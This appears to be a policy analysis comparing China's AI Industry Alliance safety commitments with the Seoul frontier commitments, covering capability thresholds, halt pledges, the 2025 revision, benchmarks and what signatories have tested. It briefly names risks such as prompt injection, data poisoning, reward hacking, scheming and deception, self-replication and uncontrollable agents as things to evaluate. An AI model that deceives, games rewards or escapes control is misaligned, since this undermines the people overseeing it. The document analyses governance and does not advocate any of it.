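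| Capability thresholds | "thresholds at which severe risks" would be intolerable | None; companies define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Safeguards tied to thresholds | Mitigations "to keep risks within defined thresholds" | "measures for risk identification and mitigation", with no level of risk attached |
| Halt commitment | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations fail | None |
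| Duty to publish a framework | "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" | None; companies "disclose safety and security governance measures" |
| Deadline | "by the upcoming AI Summit in France" | None |
| Outside evaluation | Results from "independent third-party evaluators", as appropriate | None; the "red-teaming experts" may be the company's own staff |
| Information for governments | "more detailed information" for trusted actors, including home governments, as appropriate | No mention of governments; "transparency for all stakeholders" |
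| Internal accountability | "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" | A "leader responsible for AI safety and security" and specialised teams |
| Data and infrastructure security | "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" | Encryption, access controls, "security penetration tests", action against data poisoning |
| Open-source release | No separate provision | "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" |

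The rows on thresholds, safeguards and the halt depend on one another. Without a threshold, a company has no fixed standard for judging whether its safeguards are sufficient, and nothing triggers a halt. When the UK government announced the Seoul commitments, it stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had accepted the promise to halt. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed this promise but added that regulation would have to follow.

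The alliance text is more detailed on ordinary security, as Singer acknowledges. The Seoul text has no specific promise to check training data for planted examples and no equivalent of the alliance's emergency procedures for infrastructure. The two texts differ less on open-source release than they appear to. Publishing a model's weights is one way of deploying it, so a Seoul signatory would have to check its thresholds before doing so. The alliance clause requires "appropriate" measures but does not link them to what the model can do.

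The alliance commitments also have a wider scope. The Seoul commitments do not cover face-recognition systems, and a developer whose model is slightly less capable than the best could argue that they do not cover that model. The alliance commitments do not exempt either kind of system.

Neither text gives outsiders much of a role. The Seoul commitments require a company to explain how outsiders take part "if at all", so a company with no outside involvement could comply by saying so. The alliance's version never mentions governments, although Singer writes that both texts promote transparency toward governments as well as the public. The drafters of the alliance's version may have thought it unnecessary to mention governments, since Chinese developers already had to give regulators information when they registered their models.

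### A model that helps a novice toward a biological weapon

Suppose a company runs a trial shortly before releasing a model. People with no training in biology try to plan the production of a dangerous pathogen, half with the model and half with only a search engine. Those who use the model get much further, and experts confirm that its advice is sound.

Under the Seoul commitments, the company should already have decided what such a result means. Commitment II requires it to set thresholds for severe risks and to give examples of situations it would consider intolerable. The text does not mention biological weapons, so the company must have chosen to include them. The model has reached the threshold if the company set it at meaningful help to a novice, but may not have if the company set it at help useful to a trained virologist.

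Once the model has reached the threshold, the company has to apply safeguards. Commitment III gives changes to the system's behaviour and security for unreleased weights as examples. The company might train the model to refuse such requests, add a filter, and restrict access to the weights. It must then assess the remaining risk. Under Commitment IV, it may continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that this risk would stay below the threshold. If testers can still get the help by rephrasing their questions, the company must improve the safeguards or withhold the model, and in the extreme case stop developing it. A filter on the company's own servers would not be enough if it planned to publish the weights.

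The company must also tell the public how it has carried out these steps. It may withhold details that would increase the risk, such as the advice the model gave, but it should still share them with trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate".

Under the alliance commitments, the company would have to red-team the model before release, but not necessarily for biological weapons. If it ran the trial anyway, it would compare the result with its own risk baseline, which might not cover weapons. Commitment I requires the company to outline how it identifies and reduces risks, so it should also have some procedure for responding. The text does not specify how much risk may remain afterwards.

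The company could therefore add a filter, find that it works poorly, and still release the model. If it published the weights, it would have to take "appropriate" safety measures. Commitment V would require it to inform the public of potential risks, but a general warning would probably be enough. It would not have to tell the government about the trial, and the registration process might not reveal the result.

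Releasing the model in these circumstances would break the Seoul commitments if the company had set its threshold at meaningful help to a novice. It would not break any specific promise in the alliance commitments. A Seoul signatory could avoid breaking its commitments by setting a threshold too high for any model to reach, but it would have to explain that choice in public, where critics could object.

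### A risk baseline as a threshold

An alliance signatory could reply that its risk baseline would have stopped the release. The text does not rule this out, and CAICT has used the word "baseline" when describing OpenAI's framework.

In cybersecurity, a baseline is usually a minimum that every system should meet, whereas a capability threshold marks the point at which the usual protection is no longer enough. CAICT's 2024 report uses "risk baseline" (风险基线) for a standard against which developers test their models with Project Moonshot, a toolkit from Singapore. For frontier risks, CAICT's 2026 report recommends that companies set "risk criteria" (风险准则) for how much risk they will accept. Either "risk criteria" or "risk thresholds" would have been a clearer term for the December commitments.

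To serve as a capability threshold, a baseline would need to contain:

- a severe harm, such as the production of a biological weapon;
- a level of ability fixed in advance, for example how much further novices get with the model than with a search engine;
- a test that measures this ability even when the model would normally refuse to answer, and a schedule for repeating it;
- the safeguards that become due at that level, and a way to check whether they work;
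- what the company will do if they don't work, and who has the authority to stop a release.

A minimum refusal rate would not be enough because, as with CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, a model could pass even if it has the knowledge needed to produce a pathogen. The drafters had better examples available. METR had noted in August 2024 that every frontier safety policy it studied used capability thresholds.

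A signatory's baseline could include all five parts or none of them and still comply with Commitment I. Outsiders could check only if the company published its baseline, which the commitments do not expressly require.

### Whether the alliance modelled its text on Seoul

Singer argues that "similar specific commitments and sometimes identical language" are good reasons to believe the Seoul commitments directly inspired the alliance's. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of such documents, says his article shows how the Chinese commitments "mirror" the Seoul ones. This is stronger than his own account, since he points out that the Seoul text is "fundamentally focused on establishing redlines" and the Chinese text is not.

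The titles support Singer's argument. CAICT's December 2024 report refers to the Seoul document as 前沿人工智能安全承诺, "Frontier AI Safety Commitments". The alliance's title, 人工智能安全承诺, is the same without the word for "frontier". The report also summarises the Seoul promises to set thresholds and pause when risks are too great. CAICT therefore knew the Seoul text well when it published its own, and the similar title is probably deliberate.

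The shared content is weaker evidence because much of it predates the Seoul text. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments in July 2023 and eight more joined that September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the text of those commitments, has eight items. The opening list of the Seoul commitments contains the same eight in the same order, and much of the wording is identical. Both include, for example, "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights".

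| Practice in both the White House and Seoul texts | Closest passage in the alliance text | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and external red-teaming | "red-teaming experts to rigorously test AI models" | Close, but with no mention of outside testers |
| Work toward sharing information | "Share research findings with the public" | Partial; covers research only |
| Protection of unreleased weights | Access controls and penetration tests | Partial; does not mention weights |
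| Incentives for outsiders to report flaws | "identify and report security vulnerabilities" | Partial; the company looks for flaws itself |
| Ways to recognise AI-generated content | None | No counterpart |
| Reports on capabilities, limitations and uses | "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations" | Close |
| Research on societal risks | Research, and assessment of "potential biases, discrimination" | Close |
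| AI for major challenges | "the most pressing challenges faced by society" | Close |

Seven of the eight practices have at least a partial counterpart in the alliance text. The exception is the practice on AI-generated content, and China already had binding rules on labeling such content.

These similarities cannot show that the drafters worked from the Seoul text rather than the White House one. CAICT knew both, and its report counts sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments by November 2024. Two details of the Chinese commitments are closer to the White House text. The White House text mentions "bias and discrimination", which the Seoul text does not, and it refers to "society's greatest challenges" where the Seoul text has "the world's". But this is weak evidence, because Chinese rules on AI already dealt with discrimination and "challenges faced by society" is a common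 phrase.

The identical wording doesn't settle the question either. Whole clauses of the White House text reappear in the Seoul list, but the alliance's English version shares only short stock terms with Seoul, such as "red-teaming" and "risk identification". The translator may have chosen some of these terms, since the Seoul text was an obvious guide to English usage. Singer also reports that both sets of commitments include red-teaming to identify severe threats, but the alliance's clause on red-teaming doesn't mention severe threats.

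Beyond Seoul's opening list, Commitment I of the alliance text also overlaps with Seoul's numbered commitments, since both cover risk management throughout a system's life, procedures for reducing risks, and assigned responsibility. But these are standard parts of risk management. CAICT's 2024 report describes an American government framework that covers AI systems from design to retirement, and an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023. That month, five months before the Seoul summit, CAICT released its own "AI risk management system" through the alliance. The alliance text has no counterpart to the thresholds in Seoul's Commitment II or the halt in Commitment IV, which are specific to frontier safety frameworks.

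The alliance probably took the occasion and the title for its commitments from Seoul. Its 2019 text was already a precedent for a signed pledge, and the drafters could find most of the content in general good practice. CAICT's 2026 report is consistent with this. It summarizes the Seoul commitments as a promise to develop and deploy frontier models responsibly and to complete specified tests before release, and does not mention thresholds or a halt.

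The White House text also shows that a list of good practices can cover weapons without setting thresholds. In its red-teaming item, companies promise to give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. In the biological-weapon example, a company following this text would have known what to test for but would not have promised to halt. If the alliance's drafters used the American list, they dropped its references to weapons and kept those to bias and discrimination.

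### Why the thresholds are missing

Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive because China wants AI to boost its economy and the government was concerned about the lasting effects of its crackdown on technology companies during the COVID period. The preamble to the alliance commitments fits this explanation, since it presents safety as a way to "support high-quality development".

But Beijing was already regulating AI. CAICT's 2024 report notes that the Communist Party's leadership called in July 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety, and registration of public chatbots was already compulsory. A government that wants growth might accept rules on a chatbot's answers and still oppose a rule that could stop the country's best model. Thresholds need not have been very restrictive, though, because the Seoul commitments let each company set its own. The alliance could have included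 them with little immediate burden on its members. The halt commitment would have been harder to accept, because it is meant to make a company give up a model it wants to release.

The variety of signatories may also have shaped the commitments. A threshold for help with biological weapons makes sense for DeepSeek, but much less sense for Megvii, which specialises in computer vision, or 360, a cybersecurity company. If the drafters wanted all of them to sign, they had reason to focus on duties that applied to every company, such as protecting servers and data.

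Yet the Seoul signatories were also a varied group, from OpenAI to IBM and Samsung Electronics. The Seoul text accommodated this variety by covering only frontier models. The alliance's drafters similarly included special tests for large models in Commitment II, and they could have limited thresholds to those models too. The variety of the alliance's signatories therefore explains the general wording of much of its text better than it explains the lack of thresholds. The drafters may also have settled on modest demands first, which allowed them to attract such different companies.

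Another possible reason is the alliance's remit, since government bodies created it to develop an industry. The draft of its 2019 pledge, in DigiChina's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline ‘Joint Pledge’* (2019), begins by presenting AI as a driving force for "industrial transformation". CAICT's experience is largely in product tests, standards and certificates, and the December text is most specific on similar subjects, such as penetration tests and access controls. The alliance may have considered weapons of mass destruction a matter for other parts of the state.

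CAICT was willing to discuss the subject, however. Its 2024 report warns that people could misuse AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and so threaten all of humanity. The July 2025 revision, which CnAISDA published, still had no thresholds, even though it had a broader group of sponsors. Representatives of Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to launch it. This only partly tests the remit explanation, because CAICT also led the revision.

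The drafters may also have had a technical objection to thresholds. CAICT observes in its 2026 report that companies using AI find it hard to calculate the probability that someone will use it for biological or chemical weapons. This is a good reason to be wary of thresholds that depend on such estimates. The Seoul commitments also allow capability thresholds, where the objection is weaker because a company has to measure what the model can do rather than how likely an attack is.

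In December 2024, CAICT produced both a non-binding report and the commitments for companies to sign. The report advised organisations to hold back some high-risk systems, but the commitments included neither thresholds nor a halt. This difference may be the best clue to why they were left out. The drafters may have expected companies to refuse such a promise, or the ministry to dislike it. Without an earlier draft or an account from someone involved, there is no good way to tell which. Companies that objected might change their minds once their rivals had published frameworks, but an objection from the ministry would probably remain until government policy changed.

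## What the alliance did after the signing: disclosures, a revised text and later pledges

In July 2025, seven months after the signing, eighteen companies disclosed how they were carrying out the December 2024 commitments, and CAICT led the release of a revised text with a seventh commitment. In 2026, institutes under the industry ministry turned to a new benchmark and a pledge on AI agents. This was more follow-up than the December text required, since it had set no dates. But none of the later texts and benchmarks is known to contain a capability threshold or a halt commitment.

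### What eighteen companies disclosed

CAICT describes the exercise in its January 2026 report on AI safety governance. The companies disclosed their measures on a dedicated website under six headings, one for each commitment: risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency, and frontier safety research. CAICT counts 43 disclosed practices, including the structure of safety teams, risk-management plans, safety risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures.

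It is hard to tell from this number how much the companies revealed. If 43 is the total for all eighteen, each company disclosed fewer than three practices on average, and most companies left several headings blank. But CAICT may mean 43 kinds of practice, each described by several companies, in which case the disclosures were much fuller.

The baselines are the most interesting item, because some might work as capability thresholds, but CAICT does not reproduce any. It cites OpenAI's framework as its example when it advises companies to set criteria for frontier risks. Its main Chinese example of a company setting safety goals is Alibaba, whose compliance points cover personal information, content safety, model safety and intellectual property. CAICT cites foreign companies throughout the report, so its choice of OpenAI proves little. Still, if a signatory had disclosed a baseline for biological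 weapons or cyberattacks, it would have been an obvious example for a report addressed to Chinese industry.

There is no sign that anyone had checked the disclosures by January 2026. In July 2025 CAICT said it would work with the signatories on further disclosure and on "testing and verification" (测试验证). In its report six months later, CAICT still described such tests as a future step, suggesting that trials in controlled environments and cooperation with third parties could help ensure that the disclosures are true and the measures effective. CAICT already tests many Chinese models, but a model's answers can't show whether a safety team has the authority to delay a release. Checking that would require access to a company's staff and records.

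CAICT does not name the eighteen companies in its report. It counts 22 signatories, so four made no disclosure if all 22 had signed by July. CAICT praises several signatories for particular practices, such as China Mobile for its internal guidelines on AI risks and iFlytek for its code audits. These companies may well have been among the eighteen, but CAICT does not connect the examples to the disclosures.

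### CnAISDA's part in the revised text

The revised text, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, was released on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in a session hosted by the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the conference as China's flagship AI event and notes that Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks.

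CnAISDA had launched only in February, alongside the Paris AI summit. It presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its main role as representing China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, which are government bodies that test models, CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions and runs no tests of its own. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two institutes under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

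In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) reported in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission had publicly confirmed that the government backed CnAISDA, but its exact relationship with the government remained unclear.

CnAISDA had no staff and could hardly have followed up on company pledges by itself. The preamble names CAICT as the initiative's leader, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, led the release with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the other ministry institute. CnAISDA mainly contributed its name and an international audience, which included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The preamble's English version seems to have been written for that audience. In Chinese, self-discipline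 is a key to gaining "society's trust" (社会信任), but in English it is a foundation for gaining "the trust of the international community".

CnAISDA had been bolder in its own founding document, which, as Elmgren and colleagues note, includes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also published a risk management framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. Zhang and colleagues write that it has "yellow lines" that call for stronger protection and "red lines" that can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

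Two of the organisations behind the revised text had therefore endorsed thresholds in some form, yet the text contains none. The sponsors are unlikely to have overlooked them. They may have thought thresholds were suitable for international diplomacy or a research laboratory but too much to ask of companies. CAICT may also have wanted to keep the revised text close to the December one so that existing signatories could accept it.

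Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the Shanghai conference would be an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China, and that the result would depend partly on whether concrete commitments followed. The revised text is weak evidence of such influence because most of it already existed.

### The July 2025 text compared with the original

Most of the changes are in the sixth commitment and the new seventh. The first five keep the same duties, with small changes in the English translation.

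| Part | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promises | The companies listed as signatories | "Members" of CnAISDA launch the text; no list of companies |
| I: risk management | "realistic safety risk baselines"; measures for open-source releases | "realistic security and safety risk baselines"; same measures |
| II: testing | Red-teaming before "release or update" | Same |
| III: data | Action against data poisoning, encryption, access controls | Same |
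| IV: infrastructure | Penetration tests and emergency procedures | Same |
| V: transparency | Disclosure of safety measures and a model's limitations | Same |
| VI: frontier research | Research, plus assessment of "biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" | Research, plus assessment and prevention of "abuse" |
| VII: cooperation | None | International exchange, public education, skills training |

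In the new clause of Commitment VI, companies promise to strengthen their assessment of how people could abuse AI systems "in frontier fields" and to prevent potential abuse "in high-risk scenarios". The December clause required only assessment, so the promise of prevention is new. Zhang and colleagues suggest it may refer to preventing catastrophic misuse. But the text does not define "high-risk scenarios" (高危场景), which could mean help with a biological weapon, but also fraud or an AI system in a chemical plant.

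The new wording would matter somewhat if a company released a model that helps novices work toward a biological weapon and gave it only a weak filter. Critics could now argue that the company had failed to prevent abuse in a high-risk scenario. The company could reply that a filter is a form of prevention, since the text does not specify how well the filter must work or what should happen if it fails.

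The revision also removed the December clause on "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. The new clause covers abuse, which requires a person who uses the system for a harmful purpose, so it does not cover an agent that causes harm by itself. If the old clause meant only ordinary malfunctions, the loss is small, because companies still promise to test their models for reliability. But if it meant loss of control, the revision removed the only reference to that risk. The revised text no longer mentions bias or discrimination, which Chinese rules on generative AI already cover.

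In Commitment VII, companies promise to take part in global discussions, share experience of identifying and reducing risks, and help bridge the "global intelligence divide" through education and training. This fits China's diplomacy of the time. Elmgren and colleagues report that Li Qiang announced support for a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference, and that China's international approach increasingly centred on spreading AI to other countries. A company could fulfil much of the commitment by sending staff to conferences and running training courses. Sharing experience of risk assessment could be more useful to other developers, but the commitment does not require a company to share any particular test result.

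The word "Framework" in the title can mislead readers who know the frameworks of OpenAI or Anthropic, because the July 2025 text remains a list of pledges. A company that adopted all seven would still have to decide which capabilities are dangerous, how to test for them and when to stop.

### The dispute over who signed

Four accounts of the signatories differ, and DeepSeek is at the centre of the disagreement:

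- Elmgren and colleagues write that key stakeholders, "notably including DeepSeek", were absent from the second round of commitments.
- An anonymous comment below their article calls it highly misleading. According to the commenter, the supposed second round was the alliance's plan for future work, which companies had not yet signed, and DeepSeek was among the companies that disclosed their measures in July 2025.
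- Zhang and colleagues report that five companies that had not signed in December 2024 signed the updated text.
- CAICT counts 22 signatories of the December text. It mentions the July text separately and gives no number of signatories for it.

The last two accounts are consistent, since 17 original signatories and five newcomers make 22. The same five companies most likely appear in both. CAICT may keep a single list of signatories for the two versions, or Zhang and colleagues may have assumed that companies joining after the revision had signed the revised text. Their account of the original text is not entirely reliable, because they quote a promise of "alignment checks" that does not appear in the alliance's English version.

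The commenter is right about the disclosure exercise, which CAICT later confirmed had taken place in July 2025. Representatives of institutions did release the revised text, and it appeared without a list of companies. But "work plan" is a poor description of the text, which is a set of promises that those making them adopt as a "code of conduct", in much the same language that companies had signed in December. The commenter may have meant that CAICT intended to collect signatures later. If so, it is possible that no company had signed when the text appeared and that five had signed by the time Zhang and colleagues published their paper in June 2026.

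Elmgren and colleagues do not list the companies in the second round or explain how they established that DeepSeek was missing. They may have seen a list of supporters at the conference, or they may have mistaken the disclosures for a new signing. Even if they did mistake them, their account would still contradict the commenter's, which says that DeepSeek made a disclosure.

It therefore remains unclear whether DeepSeek endorsed the July text and whether it was one of the eighteen companies. Its signature on the December commitments is undisputed, and there is no evidence that it withdrew. Even if DeepSeek stayed out of a second round, this would be weak evidence that it had lost interest in safety. The new text added little to the commitments in the old one, and a company might see no need to sign nearly the same promises twice.

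### Testing after the revised text

CAICT and the alliance updated their AI Safety Benchmark in 2025. By CAICT's account, more than 30 organisations helped launch it, and its test data covers over a million items. The tests use more than 20 attack methods, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Version 2.0 has five areas: content, protection, applications, scenarios and "frontier". The frontier area might include dangerous capabilities, but CAICT does not explain in its report what the area covers.

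CAICT's closest known work to a dangerous capability evaluation is its testing of models that write code. Its benchmark has more than 15,000 test items covering nine programming languages. Zhang and colleagues describe a November 2025 report in which CAICT evaluated fifteen such models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and found two to be high risk. One concern was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code.

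That is close to what an uplift study tests, though such a study would also measure how far the amateur could get without the model. Neither version of the commitments sets a consequence for a "high risk" rating.

CAICT has also built a database of vulnerabilities in AI systems, with a procedure for security companies and independent researchers to report them. Companies could send the reports they promise in Commitment IV there. CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risks, which will set requirements for organisation, procedures and risk control. The standard could eventually give testers a firmer benchmark than a company's own baseline.

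City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) reports that CAICT presented an Open-Source Safety Initiative for Large Models in July 2025, with partners including Ant Group, the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and the British Standards Institution. The initiative shows that CAICT thought open-source safety needed further work after signatories to the commitments had pledged only "appropriate" measures.

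In July 2026 another institute under the ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began work on its own benchmark, so the ministry's institutes had not settled on one set of tests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. The centre said that existing frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance. This could be read as a criticism of CAICT's benchmark, though the centre did not single it out.

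The planned benchmark will assess content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will combine automated stress tests with human oversight and cover 31 risks in five categories. China's April 2025 national standard for generative AI services also has 31 risk categories, which Zhang and colleagues group under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. The centre probably took its list from that standard. If so, the benchmark will mainly test for problems that Chinese regulators already deal with, and a model could do well on it even if it were very capable of helping someone build a weapon.

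### Two pledges on AI agents

Chinese companies signed two separate pledges on AI agents in 2026. Both involve Alibaba and Tencent, but only the second came from CAICT.

| | Pact on personal data | Convention on agent development |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2026 | 4 November 2026 |
| Convening body | Internet Society of China | CAICT |
| First participants | 31 companies, including Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcano Engine | 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi |
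| Subject | How agents collect, process and use personal data | Eight measures on safety, interoperability and wider use |
| Capability thresholds | None reported | None reported |
| Required tests of models | None reported | None reported |
| Outside checks | None reported | Oversight by industry associations and the public |

TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) calls the Internet Society of China the China Internet Association. The society's pact deals with a narrower problem than the December 2024 commitments and does not continue them. An agent that books travel or answers email may need access to a user's messages, contacts and payment details, and the pact is meant to standardise how companies handle such data. Large Chinese companies sign pledges of this kind with several bodies, not only the alliance, so outsiders can infer little about a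 company's priorities from its signature on any one text.

CAICT's convention is broader. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), the founding organisations released it at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Four of the eight measures mainly concern protection: trust mechanisms for agents, defences against attack, internal governance, and users' privacy and rights. The other four mainly concern growth, including shared infrastructure, compatibility between companies' agents, and faster adoption in manufacturing and commerce.

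The measure on trust mechanisms includes "verification" of agents, which probably means that one agent or service could confirm another's identity before dealing with it. It does not mean that an outside body would check whether a company had kept its promises.

The convention addresses agents, sixteen months after CAICT removed the clause on agents and uncontrollable elements from the commitments. By then, agents had become a major product for Chinese technology companies. The convention's governance measure covers internal oversight of autonomous systems, so a company might use it to decide which actions an agent may take without a person's approval. ChinaTechNews does not mention a duty to withhold an agent that its developer cannot control. The founding companies did agree to accept oversight from industry associations. CAICT's own alliance could provide this oversight if companies gave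 it access to their tests and incident records.

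## What the signatories have published and tested

By late October 2026, none of the companies known to have signed the alliance commitments appeared to have published a frontier safety framework. Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, had come closest. In August it published a new model's scores on two hacking tests and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's capabilities. DeepSeek had reportedly tested its models for dangerous capabilities but had not released the results.

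### Four levels of published practice

What a signatory has made public puts it on one of four levels:

1. The company has signed a pledge but published nothing specific about how it carries it out.
2. It has described internal processes, such as a safety team or a red-teaming procedure.
3. It has published results of dangerous capability evaluations.
4. It has published a framework with capability thresholds.

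A high score on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, is not enough for level 3. A strong result on a hacking or biology benchmark counts only if the company uses it to judge a risk, not just to advertise the model.

Level 4 requires a link between tests and decisions. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of nine AI developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes a recent example from Meta. Meta could not rule out that its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the model "high risk". It concluded that safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", the level its framework requires for release.

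The table covers the four start-ups among the signatories that develop frontier models and five of the largest technology groups.

| Developer | Highest level shown | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 3, for cyberattacks only | Two cyber benchmark scores for GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
| Alibaba | 2 | Safety work split between its model team and its security team, July 2026; no dangerous capability results for Qwen 3.5 Max |
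| DeepSeek | 2, tentatively | Methods against "reward hacking", October 2026; no dangerous capability results for V4 |
| ByteDance | 1, possibly 2 | A new safety department, October 2026 |
| MiniMax, 01.AI | 1, possibly 2 | Both the Seoul and the alliance commitments; no framework by mid-2026 |
| Baidu, Tencent, Huawei | 1, possibly 2 | Alliance commitments, December 2024 |

The levels for the last six companies are minimums. Eighteen companies disclosed measures through CAICT in July 2025. If all of them were among its 22 signatories, at least five of the nine developers in the table had described internal processes by then, but it is not known which ones.

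### What three surveys found

This report relies on Zhang and colleagues for its account of two of the surveys. In the first, Concordia AI examined thirteen Chinese developers and found that only three, which Zhang and colleagues do not name, had published the results of risk evaluations. "Risk evaluations" could include tests for biased or illegal content, so probably no more than three developers could have reached level 3 at the time. The survey came before Zhipu's August release, since Zhang and colleagues' paper appeared in June 2026.

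In the second, Siddiqui and co-authors compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents in their original languages. They found that American developers define dangerous capabilities in their safety frameworks and test for them, while Chinese developers acknowledge these practices but have not systematically adopted them. This is consistent with CAICT's reports, which describe OpenAI's framework in some detail but don't ask signatories to produce one. However, companies may run tests that their policy documents don't mention.

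The Future of Life Institute's ratings are more detailed but cover only three Chinese companies: Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. One of them was Yi Zeng, who had welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how to weight the indicators.

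The table compares the results with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which came out in December.

| | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, December 2025 | D (1.12) | D- (0.98) | D (1.02) |
| Overall, July 2026 | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) |
| Risk assessment, July 2026 | F | F | F |
| Safety frameworks, July 2026 | D- | D- | F |
| Answered the 2026 survey | Yes | No | No |

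Anthropic had the highest overall score in July, 2.66, which is only a C+. All three Chinese companies scored lower than in December, but their practices may not have worsened, because the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use between the two editions, and a new expert joined the panel.

Companies without a safety framework could still receive a D- in that domain. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers gave some credit for signing safety commitments, and a little more to Zhipu and Alibaba for their dedicated safety teams. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". A company can also reach level 4 with a weak framework. xAI has published one but received only a D in this domain and finished below both Chinese companies overall. Reviewers criticised the framework for having no clear decision-making authority, which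 left its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

The institute's grading sheets show more clearly than its grades what each company has tested. They cover five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and misalignment (a model deceiving people or pursuing goals they did not intend), and manipulation. For DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, the institute found no published evaluations in any of these areas. For Zhipu's GLM-5, it found only one relevant result, a score of 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The institute did not count this as risk assessment because Zhipu had presented it as a measure of performance.

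By contrast, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 covers tests using 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments and 15 simulated networks for the model to attack. Western developers also had gaps. The institute found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial for the model under review, and its grading sheets record no independent review of any company's own safety evaluations. Mistral, the one European company in the index, had not published a framework either.

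The institute also gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge the companies only by Western practices. According to the summary, no binding national rule or standard explicitly addressed frontier AI risks. A draft standard from Shanghai listed deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons among high-risk capabilities, but it required testing only for cyberattacks. Chinese developers therefore had no clear legal duty to run evaluations for dangerous capabilities or to publish them.

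### Whether Zhipu has a framework

In a November 2025 table on the Seoul commitments, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Zhipu had published a safety framework and was still implementing it. But in July 2026, the institute stated that the company "has no published framework".

Other researchers support the later answer. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. METR's list of twelve published frameworks, current to December 2025, includes no Chinese company. Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2026, but their finding is not fully independent because they cite METR's list and Concordia AI's survey as evidence.

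The November table does not name the document that Zhipu supposedly published. It cites Anthropic's and xAI's own survey answers for their entries. Zhipu's entry has almost the same wording as OpenAI's, which suggests that both companies chose a standard answer on a form. Zhipu probably told the institute that it had published a framework, perhaps with a more general safety policy in mind.

The July 2026 statement deserves more weight because it is more recent and followed a survey that Zhipu answered. The institute advised Zhipu to publish a "full" safety framework, so there may be a shorter document that Zhipu counted as a framework and the institute did not. Zhipu does not belong on level 4 unless someone can point to a document with thresholds.

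Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Zhipu warned that its GLM-5.3 model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would delay the public release of the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Zhipu published the model's scores on two benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and planned two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

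| Part of a framework | GLM-5.3 release |
|---|---|
| A severe harm | Cyberattacks; no other harm reported |
| A threshold fixed in advance | None reported |
| Tests with published results | CyberGym and ExploitBench |
| Safeguards tied to the result | Stronger controls and evaluation by outside partners |
| A rule for stopping | A delay of two weeks; no reported condition for extending it |

Zhipu let a dangerous capability affect its release schedule, which is the main purpose of a safety framework. In February it reported GLM-5's CyberGym score as a measure of performance, but six months later it treated the same kind of result as a reason for caution. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June, so its grades do not reflect this change.

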